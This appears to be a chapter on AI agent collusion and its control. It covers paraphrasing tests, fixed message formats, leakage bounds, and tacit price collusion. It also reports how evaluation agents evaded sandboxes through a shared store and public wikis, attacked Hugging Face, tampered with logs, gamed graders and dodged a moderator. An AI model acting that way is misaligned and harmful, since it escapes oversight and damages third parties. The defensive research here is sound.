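An overseer can test for hidden collusion by randomly applying a measure meant to prevent it. For example, before each exchange between two sellers' agents, it can toss a coin to decide whether a paraphraser rewrites their messages. The overseer then compares how often both sellers keep their prices up with and without rewriting. If they do so less often with rewriting, something the paraphraser removed was probably helping them keep prices up.

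The test doesn't require a shared key, the agents' private information or a model of what honest agents would write. Because a coin flip assigns the two groups, they differ only by chance and through the effects of rewriting. The overseer can therefore set the false-alarm rate in advance, provided that rewriting doesn't affect honest agents' results.

But the test needs a lot of exchanges. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates without and with rewriting, and $\bar p$ is their average, each group needs about

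$$n=\frac{2\bar p(1-\bar p)\,(1.96+0.842)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

exchanges. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.842 to an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. To detect a fall from 50% to 45%, the overseer needs about 1,570 exchanges per group. For two agents that talk once an hour, this would take more than four months. A fall to 40% needs about 390 exchanges per group, and a fall to 49% about 39,000. Meanwhile, the overseer has to leave half the exchanges unchanged, so it gives up half the protection that rewriting everything would provide.

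Rewriting can also damage honest content, so a fall in the joint result doesn't prove that the messages hid anything. Anwar and colleagues found that a paraphraser told to disrupt every possible hidden channel made readers less accurate even on summaries that contained nothing hidden. The overseer should therefore rewrite the messages of agents it knows to be honest in the same way, and check whether the suspects' results fall further than theirs.

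In a simulation, the overseer can also replace each message with one from a different task, as in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026). If the agents' results don't change, they probably aren't relying on the content of the messages.

The test misses codes that survive rewriting, because both groups get the same results. Agents may also develop such codes during the test. In *Despite Instructions* (2026), rewriting messages between agents that had already established a hidden code reduced the receiver's accuracy from 98.8% to 45%. When rewriting started with the first exchange, agents in all three games learned to communicate despite it, with final accuracies of 75% to 87.5%.

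Rare signals are also hard to detect. If the agents use their code in only one exchange in ten, a fall of 5 percentage points shrinks to 0.5, and the overseer needs about 100 times as many exchanges. Prices will also stay high in the rewritten exchanges if one unchanged message is enough for the sellers to agree to keep them up all month. The overseer can avoid this problem by assigning each pair of agents to one group for the whole month, but it then needs about 1,570 *pairs* per group. Even with more pairs, the overseer can't detect sellers that collude only through a shared bonus.

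## Restricted vocabularies and fixed message formats

The overseer can also give an agent fewer choices instead of randomising them. If a seller's agent may post only "busy" or "quiet", it can't hide a message in its choice of synonyms, the first letters of its words or the order of its reasons. It can still pass one bit per post by choosing between the two words, but the overseer knows that this is the limit, even if it knows nothing about the agents' code.

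### Lampson's bill

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagines a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and doesn't want it to pass the data to the program's owner. If the program does its job badly, the wrong results are evidence of that, but if it leaks data, there is usually no evidence.

The customer could forbid the service to call any other program, but Lampson considers this impractical. The service's owner also needs a copy of the bill, and the service can hide data in the amount. If the bill can be any whole number of cents from $0.01 to $655.36, it has 65,536 possible values and can carry 16 bits. Lampson estimates that restricting the form of bills could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". For example, if bills had to be multiples of $10 from $10 to $640, the 64 possible amounts could carry 6 bits.

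Eliminating the leak takes a stronger measure, which Lampson calls masking. The customer decides the amount of the bill, so the service has no influence over it. Companies already buy things this way with purchase orders. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer calculates the bill, and the vendor can refuse the job.

A program can also signal through channels not meant for communication, such as the load it puts on a shared computer, and controlling these channels can take substantial resources. If a customer can accept some leakage, Lampson suggests limiting how much information the channels can carry, which takes fewer resources.

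### Counting the permitted messages

If the overseer lets through only $K$ different messages, each one carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits, because a message can't carry more information than its entropy, which is highest when all $K$ messages are equally likely. A choice of 2 messages allows 1 bit per message, 16 allows 4, and 1,000 allows about 10. The limit holds for every sender, because neither a shared key nor a more capable model can increase $K$.

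Free text can carry far more hidden information than restricted formats. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) puts the covert capacity of typical agent messages at several bits per token. At 3 bits per token, a 50-token message could carry 150 hidden bits.

The overseer has to count every difference the receiver can detect. If the seller's agent may also post nothing, it has three choices and can pass up to 1.58 bits an hour. A fixed format can also allow more variation than it seems to. If each message names a tool, a priority and a decision in any order, the six possible orders can carry another 2.6 bits. An agent might also write the same number as "4" or "4.0", or use either of two names for the same tool. Tailor's system therefore converts each message to one standard form before checking it.

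Designers already restrict messages between agents to stop prompt injection, an attack in which an agent obeys instructions that someone has planted in a web page or an email. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) splits an agent into a part that reads untrusted text and a part that acts. Only integers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no answers and multiple-choice answers can pass from the first part to the second. None of these can contain an instruction, and the attack success rate in the paper's case studies fell to zero.

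Stopping collusion is harder, because a colluding agent doesn't need to send an instruction. It can use a single yes-or-no answer to signal a partner to keep its price up. Numbers can carry more, since an integer of unlimited length could encode a whole book. The design in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) requires a minimum and a maximum for every number. To limit hidden messages, the overseer would also have to limit precision, because a number between 0 and 1 with 15 decimal places can carry about 50 bits.

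### Wardens that remove unnecessary freedom

Computer networks offer an early example of an overseer that removes choices nobody needs. Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003), in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, built a program, called an active warden, that rewrites packets as they pass through a network's firewall. Technical standards define what each part of a packet means, so the warden can work out which parts the receiving computer needs. For example, some bits are reserved for future use, and receivers ignore them. A sender could hide data in these bits, but the warden can set them all to zero without affecting the connection.

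Fisk and colleagues' guiding idea is *minimal requisite fidelity*, in which the warden preserves just enough of the signal to satisfy its users and changes the rest so that hidden content doesn't survive. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2001), where a team was developing such wardens, contrasted this approach with detection and response, which may come only after substantial damage.

A warden can remove more hidden information when the meaning of the messages is more precisely defined. Adding noise to a packet could break the connection, but because packets have exact definitions, a warden can eliminate certain hidden channels completely, with high assurance. Images have no such definitions, so the warden can change them only as much as people will tolerate. In messages between agents, a price or a delivery date has an exact meaning, but the reasons for an offer do not.

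A warden that controls only some of the fields may achieve little. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) studies senders that automatically change their method to get past filters. If ten fields in a message can hide data and the warden fixes nine, such a sender only has to find the tenth. Fixing every unused field also causes problems when a new standard gives the reserved bits a purpose, because the warden will keep setting them to zero.

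### Keeping only the decision

Pandey and colleagues apply the same principle to what an agent's message means for the task. In their routing experiment, the sender reads an incident report and writes three lines giving the faulty system, the severity and a short summary. There are four systems and four severities, so the receiver sends each incident to one of 16 routes without using the summary.

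The overseer puts a small program, the *canonical interface*, between the two agents. The program reads the system and severity from the sender's message, works out the route, and replaces the message with a standard text for that route. If it can't find a valid system and severity, it sends "REJECT", just as the receiver would have rejected the original message. All messages with the same route therefore become identical, and the receiver makes the same decision it would have made from the original message, even when the sender chose the wrong route.

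Suppose first that the sender always chooses one of the 16 routes, so a message can carry at most 4 bits. But most of this capacity goes to the route itself, which the receiver is supposed to learn. The more useful question is how much the message can reveal about anything else. If the sender chooses the wrong route with probability $e$, the limit is

$$h(e)+e\log_2(K-1),$$

where $h(e)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $e$. Someone who already knows the correct route can learn only two more things from the message. One is whether the sender got the route right, which is worth at most $h(e)$ bits. The other, if it was wrong, is which of the remaining $K-1$ routes it chose. With 16 routes and an error rate of 1.4%, this comes to about 0.16 bits. The limit applies to the sender's plans as well as to private facts, because it covers everything in the message apart from the correct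 route.

The limit is lower when the private bit is a fair coin flip whatever the correct route is. If the sender never made a mistake, its messages would reveal only the correct route, and a receiver would guess the bit correctly exactly half the time. The real sender's messages differ from these in only 1.4% of cases, so no decoding method can raise the receiver's success rate by more than 1.4 percentage points, to 51.4%.

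The corresponding limit on leaked information is $2e$, or 0.028 bits, where $e$ is the sender's error rate. Pandey and colleagues derive it from the most a sender could leak at each error rate. This maximum is zero when the sender makes no errors and one bit when it is wrong half the time. In between, it lies below $2e$, the straight line joining those two points.

A shared key doesn't raise the limit. For any particular key, the sender is another sender with its own error rate, so the same limit applies. Averaging these limits over all possible keys gives $2e$ again.

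| Wrong routes | Most that a message can reveal about a fair private bit | Most that it can reveal about everything except the correct route | Best possible guess of the private bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 bits | 0 bits | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.002 bits | 0.015 bits | 50.1% |
| 1.4% | 0.028 bits | 0.16 bits | 51.4% |
| 10% | 0.2 bits | 0.86 bits | 60% |
| 50% | 1 bit | 2.95 bits | 100% |

In Pandey and colleagues' experiment, a public rule always recovered the private bit before they added the interface, but was right only 49.95% of the time afterward. The receiver's decision was the same with and without the interface in all 57,344 comparisons. The leaking agent misrouted 115 of 8,192 incidents. "REJECT" counted as a seventeenth possible message, which hardly changes the figures. Allowing for chance in the measured error rate, the limit on information about the private bit is 0.033 bits at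 95% confidence.

### Why the overseer doesn't need to detect anything

The interface treats every message the same way, so the overseer never has to decide whether the original contained anything hidden. The overseer doesn't need the agents' key, the private records or a model of how honest agents write. A simple parser is enough, so it doesn't need a language model either. An overseer that only reads the messages can't rule out a leak of the whole private bit.

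The overseer needs to know the sender's error rate to use the lower limits, because the interface guarantees only the 4-bit limit and a sender can leak more by making more mistakes. To measure the error rate, the overseer can look up the correct route for a random sample of incidents, as in ordinary quality control. The sender must not know in advance which incidents are in the sample, or it could make its mistakes only on the others.

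This check is much easier than looking for hidden messages, because leaking makes the agent visibly worse at its job. To pass on the whole private bit every time, the sender would have to choose the wrong route for half of all incidents. Better models also help, because if honest agents make fewer mistakes, the overseer can insist on a lower error rate, which reduces how much a dishonest agent can leak.

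### What the task has to be like

The lower limits hold only if each incident has one correct route. If several teams could handle an incident equally well, the sender can signal through its choice of team without making an error, so its error rate can't be used to detect the signal. Tailor proves that if $M$ acceptable alternatives remain and the sender can choose freely among them, it can leak at least $\log_2 M$ bits, however strict the message format is. Tailor's system breaks such ties with a public random number, but a fixed rule, such as choosing the first suitable team alphabetically, would also work.

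The correct decision may itself also reveal information. If an assistant refers someone to a cancer clinic, the clinic learns something about that person's health from the referral alone. Pandey and colleagues' limits cover only what the message reveals beyond the correct decision. An overseer that wants to conceal more has to change the task, for example by using broader categories.

The receiver must also be able to work from the decision alone. A receiver that needed the summary of the incident would no longer get it, and Pandey and colleagues exclude from their result any receiver that depends on free text.

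If the overseer could calculate the correct route for every incident, it could write the messages itself, as Lampson's customer writes the bill, and the sender would have no influence. The canonical interface is useful when the overseer can check some decisions but can't make all of them.

### One well-chosen bit

A small leak can still do a lot of harm. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) returns to Lampson's bill but supposes that the customer can check only whether the amount is roughly plausible. The service can then still pass a little information to its owner. Unlike an ordinary program, which has no reason to leak one part of the customer's data rather than another, a strategic agent can work out which fact would do the most damage, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan.

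The owner's agent may settle on the same fact without any contact with the other agent. The agents then don't have to use the channel to agree on what the signal means, so they need its capacity only for the answer, which may be a single bit.

Suppose a record contains 1,000 bits, and one of them, a diagnosis, accounts for 90% of the harm that full disclosure would cause. Cutting a channel's capacity from 1,000 bits to 1 removes 99.9% of the possible leakage but only 10% of the worst-case harm, because the agents could use the remaining bit to send the diagnosis. If every bit were equally damaging, the same cut would remove 99.9% of the harm.

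Schroeder de Witt doesn't dispute the limits on information, only the assumption that they also limit harm. That assumption is justified if the overseer can establish at least one of three things:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The agents lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is lower than the entropy of the most harmful fact they could pass on.

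An overseer can establish the first for a simple billing program, but can hardly do so for an agent whose job is to plan and negotiate. The overseer would also struggle to show that two language models trained on much the same text lack shared knowledge. That leaves the capacity, which the overseer can control.

When the private bit is fair and changes with every message, the canonical interface meets the capacity condition, because 0.028 bits per message is far below 1 bit. But if the same diagnosis lies behind every message, the leaks can add up. After ten messages, the receiver could guess the diagnosis correctly up to 64% of the time, and from the 36th message the capacity limit no longer rules out the receiver knowing it for certain. The overseer therefore has to limit both the capacity of each message and the number of messages about the same person.

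Rare facts are harder to protect. A diagnosis that applies to one person in 1,000 has an entropy of only 0.011 bits. The limit for a fair bit doesn't apply to it, and the general limit of 0.16 bits is about 14 times its entropy, so that limit doesn't rule out full disclosure. An agent could misroute every such case and raise its error rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Low average leakage therefore gives little protection to the few people whose secrets are most valuable.

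Schroeder de Witt also argues that an overseer can't reduce the capacity to zero and keep the system useful. This is too pessimistic for tasks with one correct answer. If the sender makes no mistakes, the canonical interface reveals nothing beyond the correct route, and the receiver can still do its whole job. But the argument is convincing for tasks where the sender has to use its judgement, because the sender must keep some choice over what it sends.

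Researchers who study quantitative information flow already measure leaks by their value to an attacker instead of counting bits. Schroeder de Witt points out that their models specify in advance what the attacker values, whereas strategic agents can look for the most damaging fact themselves, and concludes that designers may have to limit the harm directly. For example, the operator of the sellers' market could cap prices, and the cap would hold whatever the agents told each other.

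### Which work fits a fixed format

Fixed formats suit tasks that end in a choice from a known list, such as routing an incident, approving a payment or voting, and may improve the results on some of them. Tailor compared several ways of handling messages between agents built on small open models. A decoder predicted a hidden value from the messages, and the middle column shows how much more often it was right than always guessing the most common value would have been.

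| How the overseer handled messages | Decoder's advantage over guessing | Tasks completed exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Passed them on unchanged | 31.5 points | 62.5% |
| Passed them on and audited them | 31.5 points | 62.5% |
| Paraphrased them | 24.1 points | 59.7% |
| Required a fixed format | 0.0 points | 83.3% |

The zero in the last row applies only to the decoders Tailor tried, so it isn't a limit like the one for the canonical interface. More capable models might gain less from a fixed format because they make fewer mistakes with free text.

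In Tailor's wider tests, the decoder's advantage was only 2 to 4 points when agents wrote summaries or made group decisions, but 35 points when they planned or negotiated. Agents got 98% of the group decisions exactly right, compared with 67% of the planning tasks and 60% of the tool-use tasks. Planning and tool use often allow several acceptable answers, which makes the format harder to design and gives the agents more ways to signal.

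Jacob and colleagues show that agents can do a lot with restricted messages if the designer chooses the fields well. Their online shopping agent uses product reviews, which anyone can write. The part that reads the reviews reduces each one to two numbers, one for how strongly it supports the product, from 0 to 10, and one for how relevant it is. The shopping agent can compare products using these numbers, but it won't learn that several reviewers complained about the same broken zip.

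Their bug-fixing agent receives the file name, line number and type of bug instead of the full report. Without this information, it would have to guess where to look among possibly thousands of files. But these fields also give each message a lot of capacity, 25 bits if there are 4,096 files, 1,024 lines in each and eight types of bug. If the bug has only one location, the overseer can count wrong locations as errors and apply the limits for tasks with one correct answer.

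Fixed message formats are harder to use on long projects because nobody can list all the useful messages in advance. *Twin Agent* (2026) discusses designs in which an agent makes its whole plan before it sees any untrusted information. These designs are less suitable for work such as software engineering, where agents have to revise their approach after seeing the results of each step. A fixed format has a similar problem when an agent discovers something its designer never thought of. The overseer can include an "other" option and send those cases to a person, but this takes a lot of people's time if many cases need it.

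Designers often leave room for some free text instead. *MASBench* (2026), a test of teamwork between agents, includes a message format with one line for the agent's state, one for an observation and one short sentence in the agent's own words. The software rejects messages that contain invented quantities or unsupported coordinates. This format is meant to make messages clearer, not to prevent collusion. At 3 bits per token, a 15-token sentence could carry 45 bits, far more than the 4 bits of a routing decision, so even one free sentence can undo most of what the other restrictions achieve.

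*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* allows free text only as an exception. Some information, such as the full name of a contributor to a software project, can't be expressed as a number, a date or a choice from a list. The agent can then ask for text, but the user sees it first and can approve, edit or reject it. This works against prompt injection because a person can recognise an instruction that shouldn't be there. Approval alone wouldn't stop a well-hidden message, because it would look ordinary to the same person.

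*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* recommends limiting messages to information that the task requires. It also suggests that agents act without seeing each other's current actions, as in a sealed-bid auction. In the sellers' market, the operator could ban remarks, since a sale needs only an offer and an acceptance. But the sellers still have to name their prices. If these are whole numbers from 80 to 100, each price can carry up to 4.4 bits, and the operator can't count a seller's mistakes because no single price is correct.

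## Collusion outside the supervised channel

A canonical interface can limit what a message reveals to a few hundredths of a bit, but only for messages that pass through it. If two sellers' agents can also write to a shared file, they can bypass the interface. Between May and July 2026, agents at OpenAI found unsupervised places to write on a large scale. The sellers' agents may not need a shared file, because each can see the other's prices and respond to them. Coordinating through prices alone is called tacit collusion, and pricing programs can learn it by themselves.

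### The software store

OpenAI tests its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a program using one specified flaw. Each agent works in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to cut it off from the internet and from other agents. The agents still needed ordinary software, so OpenAI let them download it from a shared internal store called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents turned this store into a message board.

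On 12 May, an agent in a training run couldn't get a file that its task required. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, and left a note in the store asking for it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and wrote their own. The agents didn't have to hack anything to do this, because OpenAI had given them all the same password for downloading software. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board.

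The agents used the store so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July and launched a rebuilt version on 6 July that had no shared password and tighter limits on what agents could request. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents were exchanging messages through the store again, this time by creating folders whose names were the messages.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the days that followed. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the main board by 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran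 their own code on Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator access to some of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents were trying to pass their tests. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents soon worked out how to produce the passing answers without breaking into anything, but they believed that a grader would read their records and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the grader worked. METR believes that OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

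### What failed

Agents wrote the messages that METR describes in abbreviated English, and anyone with access to the store who knew where to look could have followed the discussion. Most of the 1.2 million raw entries were pieces of files, which agents encoded to fit into folder names. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, which didn't hide the content. One-way functions and shared keys therefore had nothing to do with the overseer's failure.

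OpenAI's staff saw signs of the problem several times:

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the board, and forbidden internet access | The board stayed in use |
| 27 June | A security alert, which they traced to agents using the store as a message board | Advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | The store's failure, and signs that agents had administrator access to it | Took the store offline and rebuilt it |
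| 19 July | Unusual activity on internal systems | Stopped the evaluation and, on 20 July, disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages |

Responders correctly identified the board on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. But OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board, or did not see its significance, when staff rebuilt the store in July. Staff fixed the security flaw that had given agents administrator access, but the agents still had somewhere to write.

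Even readable messages can be expensive to analyse. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, analyse the records. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators didn't notice it lying to them, but they couldn't rule that out. Agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, at least one recorded command differed from the one the agent had actually run, although all the cases the investigators found were small tests.

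OpenAI has since expanded its use of monitors that read agents' written reasoning, and says that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack. This claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made it in hindsight, and the alert on 27 June didn't prevent anything. The method may also become less reliable. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that OpenAI found that the reasoning of a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, can reveal substantially less about misbehaviour.

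Rebuilding the store kept agents from communicating through it for about two and a half days. That figure overstates how well the rebuild worked, because the ExploitGym agents that METR studied only started running at around 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and some were exchanging messages by 17:00 the next day. About six hours later, an agent that didn't know about their board independently started another in the same place, which became the main board.

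The rebuilt store still let an agent create something that other agents could see, and clearing it couldn't remove what the agents had learned. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack while the first board was in use, and later found that training had rewarded models for using improvised channels. Agents could also bypass the main board by using other parts of the store or outside file-sharing services. After the attack, OpenAI removed the store from this research environment completely.

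### The wiki

On 4 September, Von Arx and colleagues (2026) reported in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* that agents had written about 18,000 posts on public wikis, most of them on a largely abandoned German-language site. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. Reuters reported the company's confirmation the next day in *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

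These agents had the harmless job of looking up facts on the web within a time limit. OpenAI meant them to read web pages but not change them. On this wiki, however, the kind of request that normally just fetches a page could also change one. An overseer listing every way the agents could send a message might well have left out a web connection that was meant to be read-only.

The agents first posted on the German wiki on 24 May. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and cleaned up what looked like spam. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. They shared answers and ways around their restrictions. On 19 June, one agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ so that it would last longer.

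The posts stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July. Internet addresses linked to OpenAI had first visited the wiki on 21 June, so Von Arx and colleagues think the company probably intervened, though they can't be sure because they could see only what the agents had posted. They also believe these agents were a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. If so, two groups began looking for places to write at almost the same time. The first attempt to edit a wiki came on 11 May, and the first note in the software store came on 12 May. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes reports of further boards on other sites.

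The posts were on the public internet for more than three months before outsiders reported them. No theorem prevented anyone from reading them earlier.

### High prices without messages

An overseer can at least hope to find a message board. Tacit collusion leaves nothing of the kind to find.

Suppose again that a lot in the sellers' market is worth 80 to a seller and 100 to a buyer. One buyer arrives each hour and buys from the cheapest seller, and sellers with equal prices share the sales. If two sellers both charge 100, each earns 10 an hour on average. A seller that charges slightly less gets every sale and earns almost 20 an hour until its rival responds. If the rival drops its price to 80 for good, neither earns anything after that.

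Let $\delta$ be how much a seller values profit in the next hour compared with profit now. Keeping the price at 100 is worth

$$10+10\delta+10\delta^2+\dots=\frac{10}{1-\delta},$$

while undercutting is worth about 20. Keeping the price high therefore pays if $\delta$ is at least one half. With $n$ sellers, each earns only $20/n$ an hour at the high price, so $\delta$ must be at least $1-1/n$. The sellers don't have to exchange any messages about this. Each only has to see the other prices and expect a price cut to start a price war.

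A program can learn this by trial and error. In Q-learning, a simple method, the program keeps a table of estimated long-run profits $Q(s,a)$ for charging price $a$ in situation $s$, where the situation might be last hour's prices. After earning profit $r$ and arriving in a new situation $s'$, it updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right].$$

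Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly new experience replaces old. If undercutting brings in 20 now but leads to a price war, the low value of the new situation gradually lowers the estimate for undercutting. The program can learn to avoid price cuts and punish its rival's, although nobody told it to do either.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews the evidence of tacit collusion between pricing programs. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed in 2020 that two Q-learning programs selling similar but not identical products in a simulated market settle on prices above the competitive level. The programs learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price. In Germany, margins at petrol stations with a single local competitor rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This is better explained by tacit collusion than by the software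 simply helping each station set better prices, though it doesn't prove that the programs were punishing price cuts.

Language models can do the same without a long period of trial and error. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which language-model agents reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes in the prompt's wording greatly affected how high prices went. To test whether the agents' stated reasons mattered, the researchers inserted a worry about price wars into an agent's reasoning and reran the market from that point, which led to significantly higher prices than in the original run. This is stronger evidence of collusion than high prices alone, because it suggests that fear of retaliation helped cause them.

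Agents that can message each other may collude openly. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* put three buyers and three sellers in an eight-round auction with an optional chat. It told each agent to maximise profit and gave no hint of what the chat was for. Another language model then scored the logs from 0 to 10 for illegal coordination. The share of games scoring 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. The models date from 2025, and the figures depend on the scoring model's judgement. The messages were blunt, with sellers proposing minimum prices and taking turns to win. In games where sellers couldn't message each other, some made arrangements with buyers instead.

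### Auditing prices

An overseer can look for collusion in the prices themselves. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a statistical test that a regulator can run on the data a pricing program collects. A program passes if its prices were roughly the best available under the market conditions it faced, so programs that colluded on high prices fail.

The test measures *calibrated regret*, which is how much more a seller could have earned by consistently replacing each of its prices with another. If $p_t$ is the seller's price in hour $t$ and $u_t(p)$ is the profit it would have made at price $p$ with its rivals' prices unchanged, the average regret over $T$ hours is

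$$R=\frac1T\sum_p\max_{p'}\sum_{t:\,p_t=p}\bigl(u_t(p')-u_t(p)\bigr).$$

Suppose prices are whole numbers and two sellers both charge 95. Each earns 7.5 an hour on average but could have earned 14 by charging 94, so its regret is 6.5. If both charge 81, each earns 0.5 and could not have earned more at any other price, so its regret is zero. A seller that doesn't undercut because it fears a price war therefore fails the test. The regulator can apply the test without knowing whether the sellers used a code, a message board or prices alone.

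The regulator needs to know the seller's costs. If it can't rule out that each lot costs the seller 94, then a price of 95 looks competitive, because cutting it to 94 would leave no profit. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) found in experiments that a regulator with very limited knowledge of a seller's costs may miss prices above the competitive level. A seller can also fail the regulator's test for innocent reasons, such as being bad at setting prices.

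The test also takes time, because nobody can observe what a seller would have earned at a price it never charged. Hartline and colleagues' original version required programs to try every price occasionally, and the 2025 paper relaxes that requirement. If a seller tries each of 20 alternative prices in 1% of hours, then after a month it has charged each one only about seven times, and buyers have meanwhile been paying the higher price.

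### Making collusion unprofitable

A market operator can instead change the conditions that make tacit collusion profitable. The formula for $n$ sellers suggests two ways to do this. One is to attract more sellers, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* notes that both theory and laboratory experiments support the idea that collusion is harder with more firms. But by the formula alone, adding sellers gives little protection when prices change every hour. If each program weights the next hour's profit at 99.9% of this hour's, up to 1,000 sellers could in principle keep prices high.

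The other is to let sellers change their prices less often, so that a seller who undercuts its rivals keeps the extra sales for longer before they can respond. With prices fixed for a day, the same calculation shows that at most 42 sellers can sustain collusion. With prices fixed for 30 days, $0.999^{720}$ is about 0.49, which is below one half, so the threat of a price war can't stop even two colluding sellers from undercutting each other. The operator needs no evidence of collusion to adopt this rule, but honest sellers can't respond as quickly to changes in demand.

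Limiting how many sellers use the same model might also help. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of similar, patient language-model agents kept prices above the competitive level, and that differences between the agents generally weakened this collusion. A difference in model size alone did not weaken it and could even strengthen it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. An operator that required a variety of models would therefore have to know which differences matter. The OpenAI incident is also some reason to be cautious about large numbers of identical agents. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same research model, and METR suggests that this may be why they could understand notes that seemed too cryptic to make sense without context.

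Simply telling agents not to collude can be effective. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that when agents were told to avoid tacit collusion, without being told how, prices fell to about $1.03 to $1.05. This was close to the cost of producing one more unit and below the price that ordinary competition would have produced. Because the agents gave up profit they could have earned without colluding, the owner of a selling agent would have little reason to include this instruction, and a market's operator usually can't add it to someone else's agent. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI similarly found in tests that the instructions and software it uses in its products could cut agents' tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. But the ExploitGym agents had been clearly told to use only the specified flaw, and they spent days looking for ways around that instruction.

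Changing incentives may be more reliable than forbidding the behavior they encourage. Without the tasks that no model had solved, the agents at OpenAI would have had much less to discuss. Removing those tasks in advance would have been difficult, though, because an impossible task can look like a very hard one. Rewarding each agent only for its own work should remove the motive to collude that a shared bonus creates, but that wasn't enough either. ExploitGym graded each agent separately, yet some agents risked ruining their own attempts by running experiments to gather information for the others.

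### Listing every channel

To prevent agents from communicating, an overseer has to close every channel between them. A channel exists wherever one agent can change something that another can observe, such as a folder name, a web page or the load on a shared computer. If an overseer finds 20 channels and has a 99% chance of closing each one, independently of the others, the chance of closing all 20 is about 82%. Any channel the overseer doesn't find stays open and can carry far more than one bit, though one bit may be enough to do harm.

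Blocking everything by default and allowing only a few connections makes the list much shorter. But the software store was one of the connections that OpenAI had deliberately allowed. To make such a service safe, the overseer has to hide each agent's activity there from the others, for instance by giving every agent its own copy. With tens of thousands of agents running at once, as in the ExploitGym tests, that could take a lot of storage and computing power. Tacit collusion can't be prevented this way, because buyers need to see the prices.

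Defenders can detect colluding agents by the effects of their actions without knowing which channel they use to communicate. Hugging Face cut off the attacking agents on 13 July, after they had been running code on its servers for about two days. It didn't know about their message board, and OpenAI didn't tell it whose agents they were until a week later. OpenAI's alert on 19 July also came from the agents' effects on its systems, not from their messages.

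Delays in detection matter more when the harm can't be undone. Overcharged buyers can get their money back, and a penalty can deter sellers even if an audit takes months. In the earlier example, where honesty earned 10, collusion earned 12 and the penalty for discovery was 5, collusion earns less than honesty on average once the chance of discovery exceeds 40%. The penalty will affect a pricing program's behavior only if its owner includes it in the program's objective. Hugging Face could replace its stolen passwords, but it couldn't make the exposed code private again.
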